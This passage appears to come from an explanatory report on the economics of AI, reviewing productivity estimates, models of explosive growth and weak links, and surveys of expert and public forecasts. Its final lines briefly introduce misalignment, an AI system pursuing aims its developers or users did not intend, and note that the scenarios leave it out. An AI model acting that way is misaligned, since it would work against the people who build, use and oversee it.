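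The GDP figures are best read as differences from the central case. Measured this way, even *Breakthrough* adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over more than three decades. *Breakthrough* differs from *Disruption* in the labour market, much as in the wage-adjustment test of the 2026 model.

*Disappointment* also shows that slow adoption can do harm. Investors have paid for data centres because they expect large profits. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that lower profit expectations could reduce investment and set off an abrupt fall in financial markets. This could happen even if AI raises productivity, because competition might force AI companies to pass the gains on to their customers.

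### What official forecasters assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth slightly. Dynan and colleagues report that the increase is 0.1 percentage points a year of total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector, which is about three quarters of the economy. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, gives the resulting gain as 1 percent of output by 2036. CBO lists AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast.

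The IMF gave a wider range in January 2026. It said AI could lift global growth by 0.3 percentage points that year, and by 0.1 to 0.8 points a year over the medium term, if the productivity gains materialise (Financial News, 2026).

| Estimate | Gain over about a decade | What keeps it small |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP +0.66% | AI is worth using for less than 5% of tasks |
| CBO | Output +1% | TFP growth rises by only 0.1 points a year |
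| Arnon | TFP and GDP +1.5% | Firms automate 23% of exposed tasks, and adopt AI slowly |
| Oxford Economics, central case | Productivity +3.5% | Gradual diffusion |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024, United States | TFP +2.5 to 6% | Adoption, and the drag from slow-growing sectors |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, United States and Britain | Labour productivity +4 to 14% | Speed of adoption |

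The rows measure slightly different things. For example, labour productivity usually rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more capital. But these differences can't explain most of the gap between Acemoglu and the OECD economists, whose TFP estimates are roughly four to nine times his.

Dynan and colleagues ask what would happen to the US budget if AI had larger effects than the Congressional Budget Office assumes. Three of their four scenarios add 0.5 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, which makes GDP about 5 percent larger after 10 years and 16 percent larger after 30. The fourth adds 1 percentage point a year, but employment falls by 6 percent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the income distribution. Dynan and colleagues assume that additional investment makes up for the missing workers, so the job losses don't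 reduce GDP in this scenario.

In their first scenario, where everyone's income rises by the same proportion, federal debt after thirty years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than CBO's projection of 175 percent. But 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. If Congress kept programmes growing in line with incomes, as it mostly has in the past, much of the improvement would disappear. With small gains and slow adoption, governments therefore could not count on growth to pay for large transfers to workers.

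### What the data show by late 2026

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, with most of the analysis complete by June. They find that AI use is growing fast, but that most firms still use it little or not at all. They describe its effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, and its effect on productivity as small. US productivity growth has picked up recently, but they attribute this to causes that predate generative AI. The effects of building AI are easier to see, with sharp rises in data centre investment and memory chip prices.

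Adoption figures depend on what a survey counts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. In late 2024, a household survey that Arnon cited had already found that 26 percent of workers used generative AI at work. The two figures can differ because employees can use a chatbot before their firm adopts one. Neither survey measures how much of the work AI does.

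The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in the August 2026 update of their study of early careers, find no widespread displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. Firms can hire fewer beginners long before they lay anyone off, so such a gap could appear before wider job losses. The gap could also partly reflect the end of the software hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Arnon found a similar pattern in earlier data. Employment in the few jobs that AI could do entirely fell sharply in 2024, to 0.75 percent below its 2021 level.

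Danish data show much smaller gains than experiments do. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects above 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. This is compatible with the large gains in experiments, since a 30 percent gain on a tenth of someone's work is a 3 percent gain overall. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they mostly capture the use of chatbots rather than AI agents that carry out long tasks alone.

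A large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain for customers, as it has in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan. Developers still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. The clinic formula gives the same 30 percent rise if writing code makes up 36 percent of the work and the elasticity is 0.5, because 1/(0.36/2.8 + 0.64) is about 1.3.

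### Why small effects today don't settle the question

Small effects in 2026 are consistent with both the extreme and the modest scenario, because both start with AI doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work and they hardly differ until after 2027. That much AI would have raised TFP by only 0.25 to 0.7 percent in total, depending on which scenario's gain per task is used. A gain of that size, spread over several years, is hard to detect in national statistics, and Arnon's projection of 0.01 percentage points for 2025 would be impossible to detect.

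The data are evidence against any claim that AI has already transformed the economy. They are much weaker evidence about 2030, because fast and slow adoption look similar in the early years.

Data on firm adoption may distinguish the scenarios sooner than GDP does. The Census figure rose four percentage points in eight months, or six points a year, and at that pace it would reach a little over 40 percent of firms by the start of 2030. The extreme scenario requires AI to be used in 60 percent of the instances of affected tasks by then. Because large firms do a disproportionate share of the work, the current pace doesn't strictly rule this out, but adopters would have to use AI for nearly everything it can do. Unless adoption clearly accelerates in 2027 and 2028, the extreme scenario would become hard to defend, however capable the models were.

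## Could growth become explosive, and what would hold it back?

Most of the small estimates leave out AI that does research. If AI could also find new ideas, each advance could help produce the next, and growth might keep speeding up. Growth is *explosive* when it runs far above the historical rate, and in some models the growth rate rises without limit. Economists disagree about whether AI could cause this, mainly because they assume different things about how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the tasks still left to people would limit growth.

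### More machines, better machines

One route to explosive growth is machines that build machines. If robots can run a robot factory and build the next one, the economy can grow as fast as people reinvest its output. Growth is then very fast but steady, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where the economy grows 18 percent a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of such models, treats this as a robust result that requires only the full automation of production, even if people still do all the research.

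The other route is AI that produces ideas. Unlike a machine, an idea can be in use at every firm at once, so a better design makes all machines of that type more productive. In Korinek and Suh's model, an idea raises A, which increases the growth rate after full automation. If machines also find the ideas, A keeps rising and growth keeps speeding up.

Some models then reach infinite output on a particular date. Suppose an economy grows by 3 percent a year now, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The economy doubles after 17 years, again after 8 more and again after another 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), whose paper started much of this literature, call this a type II singularity. In a type I singularity, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. No real economy can produce an infinite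 amount, so a model with a type II singularity must stop being accurate by the date the singularity occurs.

### Korinek and Suh's condition

Korinek and Suh divide research into tasks, as they do production. Φ is still the share of production tasks that machines can do, and Γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks. A third number, θ (theta), describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries are already gone. Their Proposition 11 states that growth becomes explosive once

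Γ / [(1−Φ)·(1−θ)] > 1.

The left-hand side measures the strength of a feedback loop. Suppose a new idea raises A by 1 percent. Output rises, people invest some of it, and the capital stock eventually becomes 1/(1−Φ) percent larger, which is 2 percent if machines do half of production. Some of this capital does research, and each extra percent of capital eventually raises A by Γ/(1−θ) percent. If this research raises A by more than the original 1 percent, the next round is bigger, and growth accelerates until output becomes infinite.

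A weaker loop still amplifies progress. Each round is smaller than the last, but together they add up to twice the original gain at a strength of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9.

The value of 1−θ matters a lot. Korinek and colleagues use the estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy from Bloom and colleagues (2020). At that value, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by only about 25 percent. The table applies the condition to this value and to more optimistic ones.

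| 1−θ | Automation needed if research and production are equally automated | Automation of production needed if machines do all research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | None |
| 1 | 50% | Any amount above zero |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 3.1 | 76% | 68% |

The last row implies that AI could do all research without setting off an explosion, if the rest of the economy stayed as it is. In this version of the model, Φ equals the share of income that goes to capital, which is about 0.4 in the United States today. With fully automated research, the strength of the loop would be 1/(0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54. Research would speed up and growth would rise for a time, but each round of gains would be smaller than the last.

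Korinek and Suh point out, however, that enough automation of production always makes growth explosive. If machines did 97 percent of production, automating a tenth of research would be enough to cause an explosion even at 3.1. The two routes reinforce each other because an economy that can quickly build more machines can also increase its number of researchers.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that people save a constant share of output, that the division of capital between production and research never changes, and that machines don't wear out. Its most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, whereas Korinek and Suh elsewhere assume that it is lower. When it is one, plentiful machines can always partly make up for scarce people, so a shortage of people never puts a fixed limit on output. Korinek and Suh also simulate a version with a more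 general production function and households that choose how much to save. Growth accelerates in that version too, and the singularity arrives shortly after year 10.

Aghion, Jones and Jones had already suggested that growth could behave this way, but they put more emphasis on bottlenecks and mention explosive growth as a possibility if AI fully automates both production and research. Proposition 11 relies on a proof by Trammell and Korinek.

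### Wages rise too

Automated research can reverse the wage collapse. In the AGI worlds, the wage falls to A and stays there because A is constant. When machines do research, A rises, and the wage rises with it. Under Proposition 11, the wage of production workers also becomes infinite.

Workers might wait a long time for this recovery. The wage returns from 0.5 to its starting level of 1.40 only once A has risen 2.8-fold. That takes about a century if A grows by 1 percent a year, close to the recent pace of TFP growth, but only ten years at 10 percent. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the labour share falls even as wages accelerate, so workers get richer, but much more slowly than the owners of machines.

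### Models in which AI progress depends on spending

Korinek and Suh assume AI improves at a fixed rate, but other economists have built models in which its progress depends on how much people invest in it. An early example is Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023), which models how growth could take off as AI approaches AGI but doesn't focus on wages.

*GATE* (2025), by Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, is an *integrated assessment model*, a term from climate economics for a model that combines the economy with a physical or technical process. It joins a compute-based model of AI development, a model of how AI automates tasks, and a growth model in which investment responds to expected returns. Investors fund compute, which, along with better algorithms, allows AI to do more tasks. That raises output, which funds more compute. The model also includes adjustment costs,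 which make rapid expansion expensive.

Epoch AI offers *GATE* as an online tool in which users can change the settings and try out policies, so a growth path from it means little without the settings that produced it.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that improve one another. For example, better software could help engineers design chips, and better chips could speed up software research. The paper also includes the economic loop from the previous model, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

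Links between fields can make progress accelerate even when it would fade out in each field on its own. This would happen if two fields each had an internal feedback loop of strength 0.8 and also passed feedback of 0.3 to each other. The combined strength would be 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is above 1, so progress would accelerate in both.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other fields, and a singularity follows within six years. This threshold is much lower than the one in the last row of the table above. Part of the difference may arise because the estimate of 3.1 is based on past productivity in the whole economy, while the simulation is fitted to trends in AI progress, which has been far faster.

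However, AI trends may be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve. If progress came mainly from larger investment in compute, as Thompson and colleagues report for language models, adding researchers, human or artificial, would speed it up less than the trend suggests. The feedback loop would then depend on building chip factories and power plants, which takes longer than writing software.

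Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives roughly a 50 percent chance that better AI software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress, 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and 80 percent for producing more chips alone. These odds are judgements, though the piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists behind the 2026 simulation. The odds refer to AI progress, which could accelerate for years before GDP does.

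### Weak links

The main argument against an early explosion in growth is that bottlenecks would remain, because people would still do some essential tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks *weak links*. If every task but one were done in infinite amounts, total output would equal the output of that one task.

Suppose machines do a share β of all tasks, in unlimited amounts and at no cost, and people do the rest. Relative to an economy in which people do everything, output per worker can then rise to at most

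[1/(1−β)]^(1/(1−σ)).

The table shows this limit for three values of the elasticity σ.

| Tasks done by machines | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

Even unlimited machines for half of all tasks would make the economy less than three times as productive if the elasticity σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti choose. If σ is one, as Proposition 11 assumes, the productivity gain has no limit.

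As in the business-as-usual world, growth in such an economy is the automation rate divided by 1−σ. At σ = 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 1.4 percent, and automating 10 percent gives 14 percent. Weak links therefore don't rule out rapid growth, but they make it depend on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated. This helps explain why Davidson and colleagues can include bottlenecks and still get explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

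Jones and Tonetti also use US data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. In the private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that people getting better at their tasks and other causes together contributed about −0.1 percentage points, which leaves 1.3 points for machines improving faster than people.

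To keep benefiting from better machines, firms have to automate more and more tasks. If they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines and people had still improved as they did, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks, while the tasks left to people held back total output.

These results depend partly on estimates by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool of which tasks firms automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti used the tool because no official data show this, and they call the measurement "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. In their March 2026 draft, they warn that the numbers may change.

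They then let automation speed up research, which in turn leads to more automation, and simulate two futures:

- **AI continues past patterns.** The model follows the history of the private business sector. Growth accelerates for at least 50 years, but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.
- **AI breaks with the past.** The whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where TFP grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. Incomes become infinite around 2060.

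So weak links delay the explosion but don't always prevent it. In the fast case, it happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. This timing differs from the six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues largely because they assume that machines already do all software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti have machines take over research gradually.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones also argues that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its dangers. Raising output requires improving nearly every link, but someone who misuses AI can do great harm by breaking just one, such as by hacking the financial system.

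### Why research hardly matters in the 2026 scenarios

In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. They call this surprising, but it follows from how the model represents research.

Research receives a set share of GDP, which was 3.5 percent in 2024 and rises slowly with or without AI. AI speeds up research only by raising GDP, and with it the research budget. If AI raises GDP by 5 percent, the budget also rises by 5 percent, and annual TFP growth from new ideas goes from 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent.

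In the extreme scenario, the research budget is 32 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger. If the budget stayed 32 percent larger, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades.

The short horizon matters as much as the small budget. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year. If AI doubled that rate from mid-2026 onward, the stock would be only about 6 percent higher by the start of 2030 than without AI. Research could have a large effect by then only if it sped up many times over.

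The model's feedback loop is also far too weak for an explosion. With its parameter values, when new ideas raise output by 1 percent, the extra output funds research that eventually raises the stock of ideas by another 0.35 percent. If output rises in step with ideas, as it would in the long run, the successive rounds raise output by about 1.5 percent in total.

Korinek and colleagues say their result is likely a lower bound, because the model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. In the model, new ideas make people more productive at all their tasks, but they don't make AI better or allow it to take over more work. Any benefit from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, therefore has to be included in the scenario's assumptions about AI. In the extreme scenario, for example, the gain per task rises from 0.45 to 0.80 in log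 units, and part of that rise could represent AI improving itself.

The small research effect is therefore not evidence against recursive self-improvement. Someone who expects AI to improve itself quickly would choose higher values for what AI can do and how much it helps. By 2030, those values would affect output mainly through office work, because the model limits AI to cognitive tasks.

### Where the models part ways

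The economists on the two sides don't belong to separate schools. Charles Jones and Korinek both helped write the 2026 scenarios. Jones also helped write the 2019 paper on singularities and the weak-links paper, and Korinek helped write the paper that finds a singularity within six years. The papers use closely related equations but get very different results because their settings differ.

| Quantity | Setting that favours an explosion | Setting that delays or prevents it | Main evidence |
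|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 1, in Proposition 11 | 0.3, in Jones and Tonetti | Estimates for capital and labour; income earned by computers |
| Difficulty of finding ideas, 1−θ | Near or below 1 | 3.1, in the 2026 scenarios | Productivity of the whole economy; trends in AI |
| Speed at which machines take over research | Software research already fully automated | Past pace of automation | Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation |
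| Resources nobody can expand | None | A substantial share of income | Depends on how well capital can replace them |

The evidence is best for the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates averaging 0.3 in a review by Gechert and colleagues, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. These studies measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Firms can replace labour partly by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

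Computers provide a second piece of evidence. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would spend a growing share of income on it. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that its share shrank even though businesses used far more of it, as one would expect with an elasticity below one.

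Both kinds of evidence concern the production of goods and services, and the elasticity between research tasks could be different. Research may have fewer weak links than the rest of the economy if a thousand cheap simulations can replace a slow laboratory experiment, or more if every drug candidate still needs a clinical trial. Korinek and Suh's formula for research assumes an elasticity of one, and the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite can't be used to test that assumption.

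The value of 1−θ probably differs between fields too, and an economy-wide estimate averages over them. A feedback loop could therefore take hold in software while new medicines remained as hard to find as ever. But GDP would accelerate only if progress in software also raised output elsewhere, because weak links in the rest of the economy would otherwise hold it back.

Land, minerals and energy could also stop an explosion. Korinek and Suh think it likely that such resources will eventually limit both production and research, but they don't build a model that combines scarce resources with automated research. Combining their two formulas gives a rough estimate of how much scarcity matters. Suppose machines do all production and 1−θ is 3.1. If scarce resources receive 10 percent of income, growth still becomes explosive once machines do 31 percent of research, because new ideas make up for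 the shortage. At a 30 percent share, machines have to do 93 percent of research, and at 40 percent, even fully automated research isn't enough. This calculation assumes that capital can always partly replace land and minerals, and that research needs neither, so it probably understates their importance.

The speed at which machines will take over the remaining research tasks is the hardest of these quantities to estimate from history. Past automation mostly replaced physical and routine work. Jones and Tonetti get either explosive growth by 2060 or growth of 2.5 percent in 2075, depending on which industry's history they use. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research no longer needs people and show what could follow. Their six-year figure therefore can't serve as a forecast without an estimate of when that will happen.

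## What do experts and the public expect under each scenario?

Economists mostly expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but they also expect the US economy to grow at close to its usual rate. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 560 people how fast AI will progress and what it will do to the economy. The answers are forecasts, unlike the scenarios in the previous sections. They came from five groups:

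- 69 economists, nearly all of whom study AI, growth or technological change;
- 27 employees of AI companies;
- 25 AI policy researchers;
- 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts;
- 401 members of the public.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 3 percent of them finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Weighting the answers by experience and continent changed the results little, but it can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend eight hours on a survey. Two of the co-authors, Halperin and Trammell, have also written about explosive growth, so the survey's designers weren't all sceptics about fast growth.

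### Three speeds of AI progress

Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Does half of the jobs that take a person one day | Does almost all jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelancer |
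| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded participants that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. The rapid scenario falls short of AGI, because in it AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all.

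### What they forecast

Taking all their uncertainty into account, economists forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Most official and private forecasts for the first period are about 2 percent. The 2.5 percent is a median, so even a 14 percent chance of an extraordinary boom would hardly affect it. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are better evidence of what economists think very capable AI would do.

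| Forecast for about 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Growth, percent a year | Range for growth | Labour force participation | Wealth held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 | 55% | 80% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 | 58% | 80% |

The range runs from the median participant's 10th percentile to the median participant's 90th. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

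These changes would be large, but each has a precedent. The last decade in which the US economy grew by more than 3.5 percent a year was 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939, and held 71 percent in 2023. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the missing workers to AI, and the rest mostly to an ageing population.

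Economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent under rapid progress, about half the rate in the extreme 2026 scenario. They expect many people to stop looking for work, who then wouldn't count as unemployed. They also expect the median household's real income to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 by 2050.

Forecasts vary widely around the medians. At least a quarter of the AI experts (the company staff and policy researchers together) forecast growth of 10 percent or more under rapid progress. The economists' combined answers imply about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45 percent, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

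Economists and the public differ more about policy than about growth. When asked about policies without reference to a specific scenario, 72 percent of economists supported retraining displaced workers. Only 14 percent supported guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 57 percent of the public. Some economists added that retraining might not keep up with rapid automation.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

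Karger and colleagues tested whether economists' forecasts differ because they disagree about the pace of AI progress or about its economic effects. The test works like randomly drawing whether AI progress is rapid, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's range of possible outcomes. A *variance decomposition* divides the total variation in the resulting growth rates among its sources.

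| Source of variation in growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how much growth a given pace of AI progress would bring | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about how much growth it would bring | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure how fast AI will progress | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement about economic effects. The same is true of labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement about economic effects accounts for 40 percent of the variation and disagreement about AI for 0.2 percent.

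The economist Tom Cunningham had come to the opposite view. He collected published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Published forecasts cover a much wider range than the survey answers. Their estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

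Both findings can be right, because the pace of AI has a large effect on growth forecasts only for people who think rapid progress would change growth a lot. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability below 7 percent, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, as the median economist roughly believes, raising its probability from 7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by about 0.1 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 18 percent, the same change in probability would raise expected growth by 2 points. The pace of AI could therefore be the main remaining disagreement among people who accept the AGI models.

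One weakness of the decomposition is that it treats slow and moderate progress as one case, so it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't overturn the result, because although economists' probabilities for slow progress vary widely, their 2030 growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 percentage points apart (2.0 and 2.6 percent). By a rough calculation, the misclassified disagreement is about 2 percent of the total variation, well below 16 percent.

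Karger and colleagues also warn that two people may imagine different AI systems under the same label. Participants' written explanations suggest that this had a limited effect. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

A shorter version of the survey, given to a separate panel in February 2026, offers some support for their conclusion. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, double the figure in the main survey, but still forecast 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29, rising to 3.0 percent in the late 2040s.

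### Why 3.5 percent and not 18?

The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent is far below the 15 percent in the extreme 2026 scenario and the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. The economists might doubt the assumptions behind those higher numbers, or they might not have thought through what such capable AI would do.

Some of the gap is a difference in measurement, because the 15 percent is growth in a single year, whereas Karger and colleagues asked about five-year averages. Over 2025–29, growth averages about 2.3 percent in the modest scenario, 3.7 percent in the substantial scenario and 7.9 percent in the extreme scenario. For the same years, economists forecast 3.3 percent under rapid progress, which is close to the substantial scenario.

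Korinek and Suh's figure of 18 percent could be as low as 3 percent with other settings that fit today's data equally well, so someone could forecast 3.5 percent and still take AGI seriously.

In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and problems unrelated to AI, such as trade wars and an ageing population. The first two reasons correspond to the models' assumptions about the speed of diffusion and the supply of capital.

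The economists' numbers for 2030 fit this explanation well. They expect people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours under rapid progress and 8 percent under slow progress. If AI makes those hours about 35 percent more productive, as in the modest 2026 scenario, the additional use would raise labour productivity growth by about 1 percentage point a year over five years. The economists' growth forecasts differ by 1.2 points, with 3.2 percent under rapid progress and 2.0 percent under slow progress. They seem to have assumed limited use of AI and gains similar to today's, and worked out the consequences sensibly.

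Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for low growth in 2050. By then, AI would have surpassed people at most tasks twenty years earlier, and economists expect people to use it in 62 percent of working hours. For growth to be only 3.5 percent, either AI must add little to the work it assists, or the remaining human work must hold back the rest of the economy.

Several other answers suggest that some economists didn't follow the scenario through:

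- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all paralegals and clerical workers by 2030. Economists nevertheless expect white-collar jobs to make up 20 to 21 percent of the labour force in both 2030 and 2050, about the same as today.
- They gave nearly the same answers about which occupations would grow by 2030 whether or not they assumed rapid progress, although few people rated each occupation.
- Some argued that GDP would suffer because people would leave the workforce. In the AGI models, machines take over those people's work.
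- The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't identify what would stop growth if machines could do most work.

Karger and colleagues also suspect that participants stayed too close to past values because the survey displayed historical data prominently. In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had studied the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he concluded that "things would go bananas".

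Participants with the highest growth forecasts were more willing to imagine a transformed world. They expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all other factors, and some wondered whether US GDP would still be a useful measure, or whether the United States would still exist.

Doubts about adoption explain the 2030 forecasts well, but the 2050 forecasts probably also reflect a reluctance to move far from historical experience. We can't tell from the written explanations how much each contributed, because people don't always write down what determined their number. Participants also had little incentive to be accurate, since Karger and colleagues paid them by the hour or a flat fee and gave prizes only for good explanations.

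### What 10,980 US adults expect

For their 2026 paper, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults about AI and calculated what the answers would mean for the economy, rather than asking them for economic forecasts. The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey in August 2026.

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. Seventy-five percent expected that by 2030 it could write routine business emails, 52 percent that it could run a small online business without employees, and 39 percent that it could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Another 40 percent said AI would never make such a discovery.

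Four other questions covered how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a job in a new occupation.

| Median answer | Model input | Modest / substantial / extreme |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do six of the eight tasks | Affected tasks: 0.44 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| People use AI for 40 percent of what it can do | Diffusion: 0.40 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.6 |
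| AI cuts the time for a suitable task by about a third | Gain per task: 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 |
| AI does about half of its work alone | Automation share: 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.90 |
| A displaced worker needs about eight months | Search discount: 0.064 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.04 |

Korinek and colleagues calculated the first input by multiplying six eighths by 0.95, because some office work will still need a person on site, and by 0.62, the cognitive occupations' share of the economy's work. They calculated the last input by multiplying the normal search discount of 0.17 by the ratio of a normal three-month job search to the respondent's answer.

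They then ran the model separately on each person's answers. At the median, GDP in 2030 was 8.6 percent higher than without AI, and unemployment was 4.6 percent. Both figures are close to the substantial scenario, in which GDP is 8.3 percent higher, but the respondents expect AI to be able to do more tasks than that scenario assumes and to automate fewer of them. Views varied widely, and the middle half of the results for GDP runs from 3 to 19 percent.

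The match is less reliable than it looks, partly because Korinek and colleagues took the inputs they didn't ask about, such as the number of new tasks and the supply of capital, from the substantial scenario. Also, only 3,259 people contributed to the results, because about half of the respondents answered questions about 2027 instead and many others were unsure about at least one item. The people left out may well have had less definite views about AI.

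The gain per task is especially uncertain. Korinek and colleagues asked how much time today's AI saves, then applied the answers to 2030. The median respondent was also almost exactly on the border between "a little less time" (a gain of 0.22) and "about half the time" (0.69). The 0.44 figure is an estimate between the two. With the other median answers unchanged, AI's productivity effect would be three times as large at 0.69 as at 0.22.

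Estimates of how much work AI can do depend on the wording of the question. People in cognitive occupations expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their own working hours, whereas the list of eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using 27 percent would lower the first input from 0.44 to 0.17, below even its value in the modest scenario. The approximation in the section on the 2026 model would then give a GDP gain of only about 4 percent.

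The public also gives lower growth forecasts when asked directly than the model does. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast average growth of 2.4 percent for 2025–29, while the model's median result for US adults implies about 3.7 percent. The surveys covered different people at different times, but economists show a similar gap. People may expect AI to be capable and widely used without expecting the economy to grow much faster, either because they haven't connected the two or because they think the connection is weaker than the model assumes.

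## What do the scenarios leave out about misaligned AI?

Korinek and Suh's four worlds and the three scenarios for 2030 assume that AI does what its owners want. Neither set can represent *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users didn't intend.

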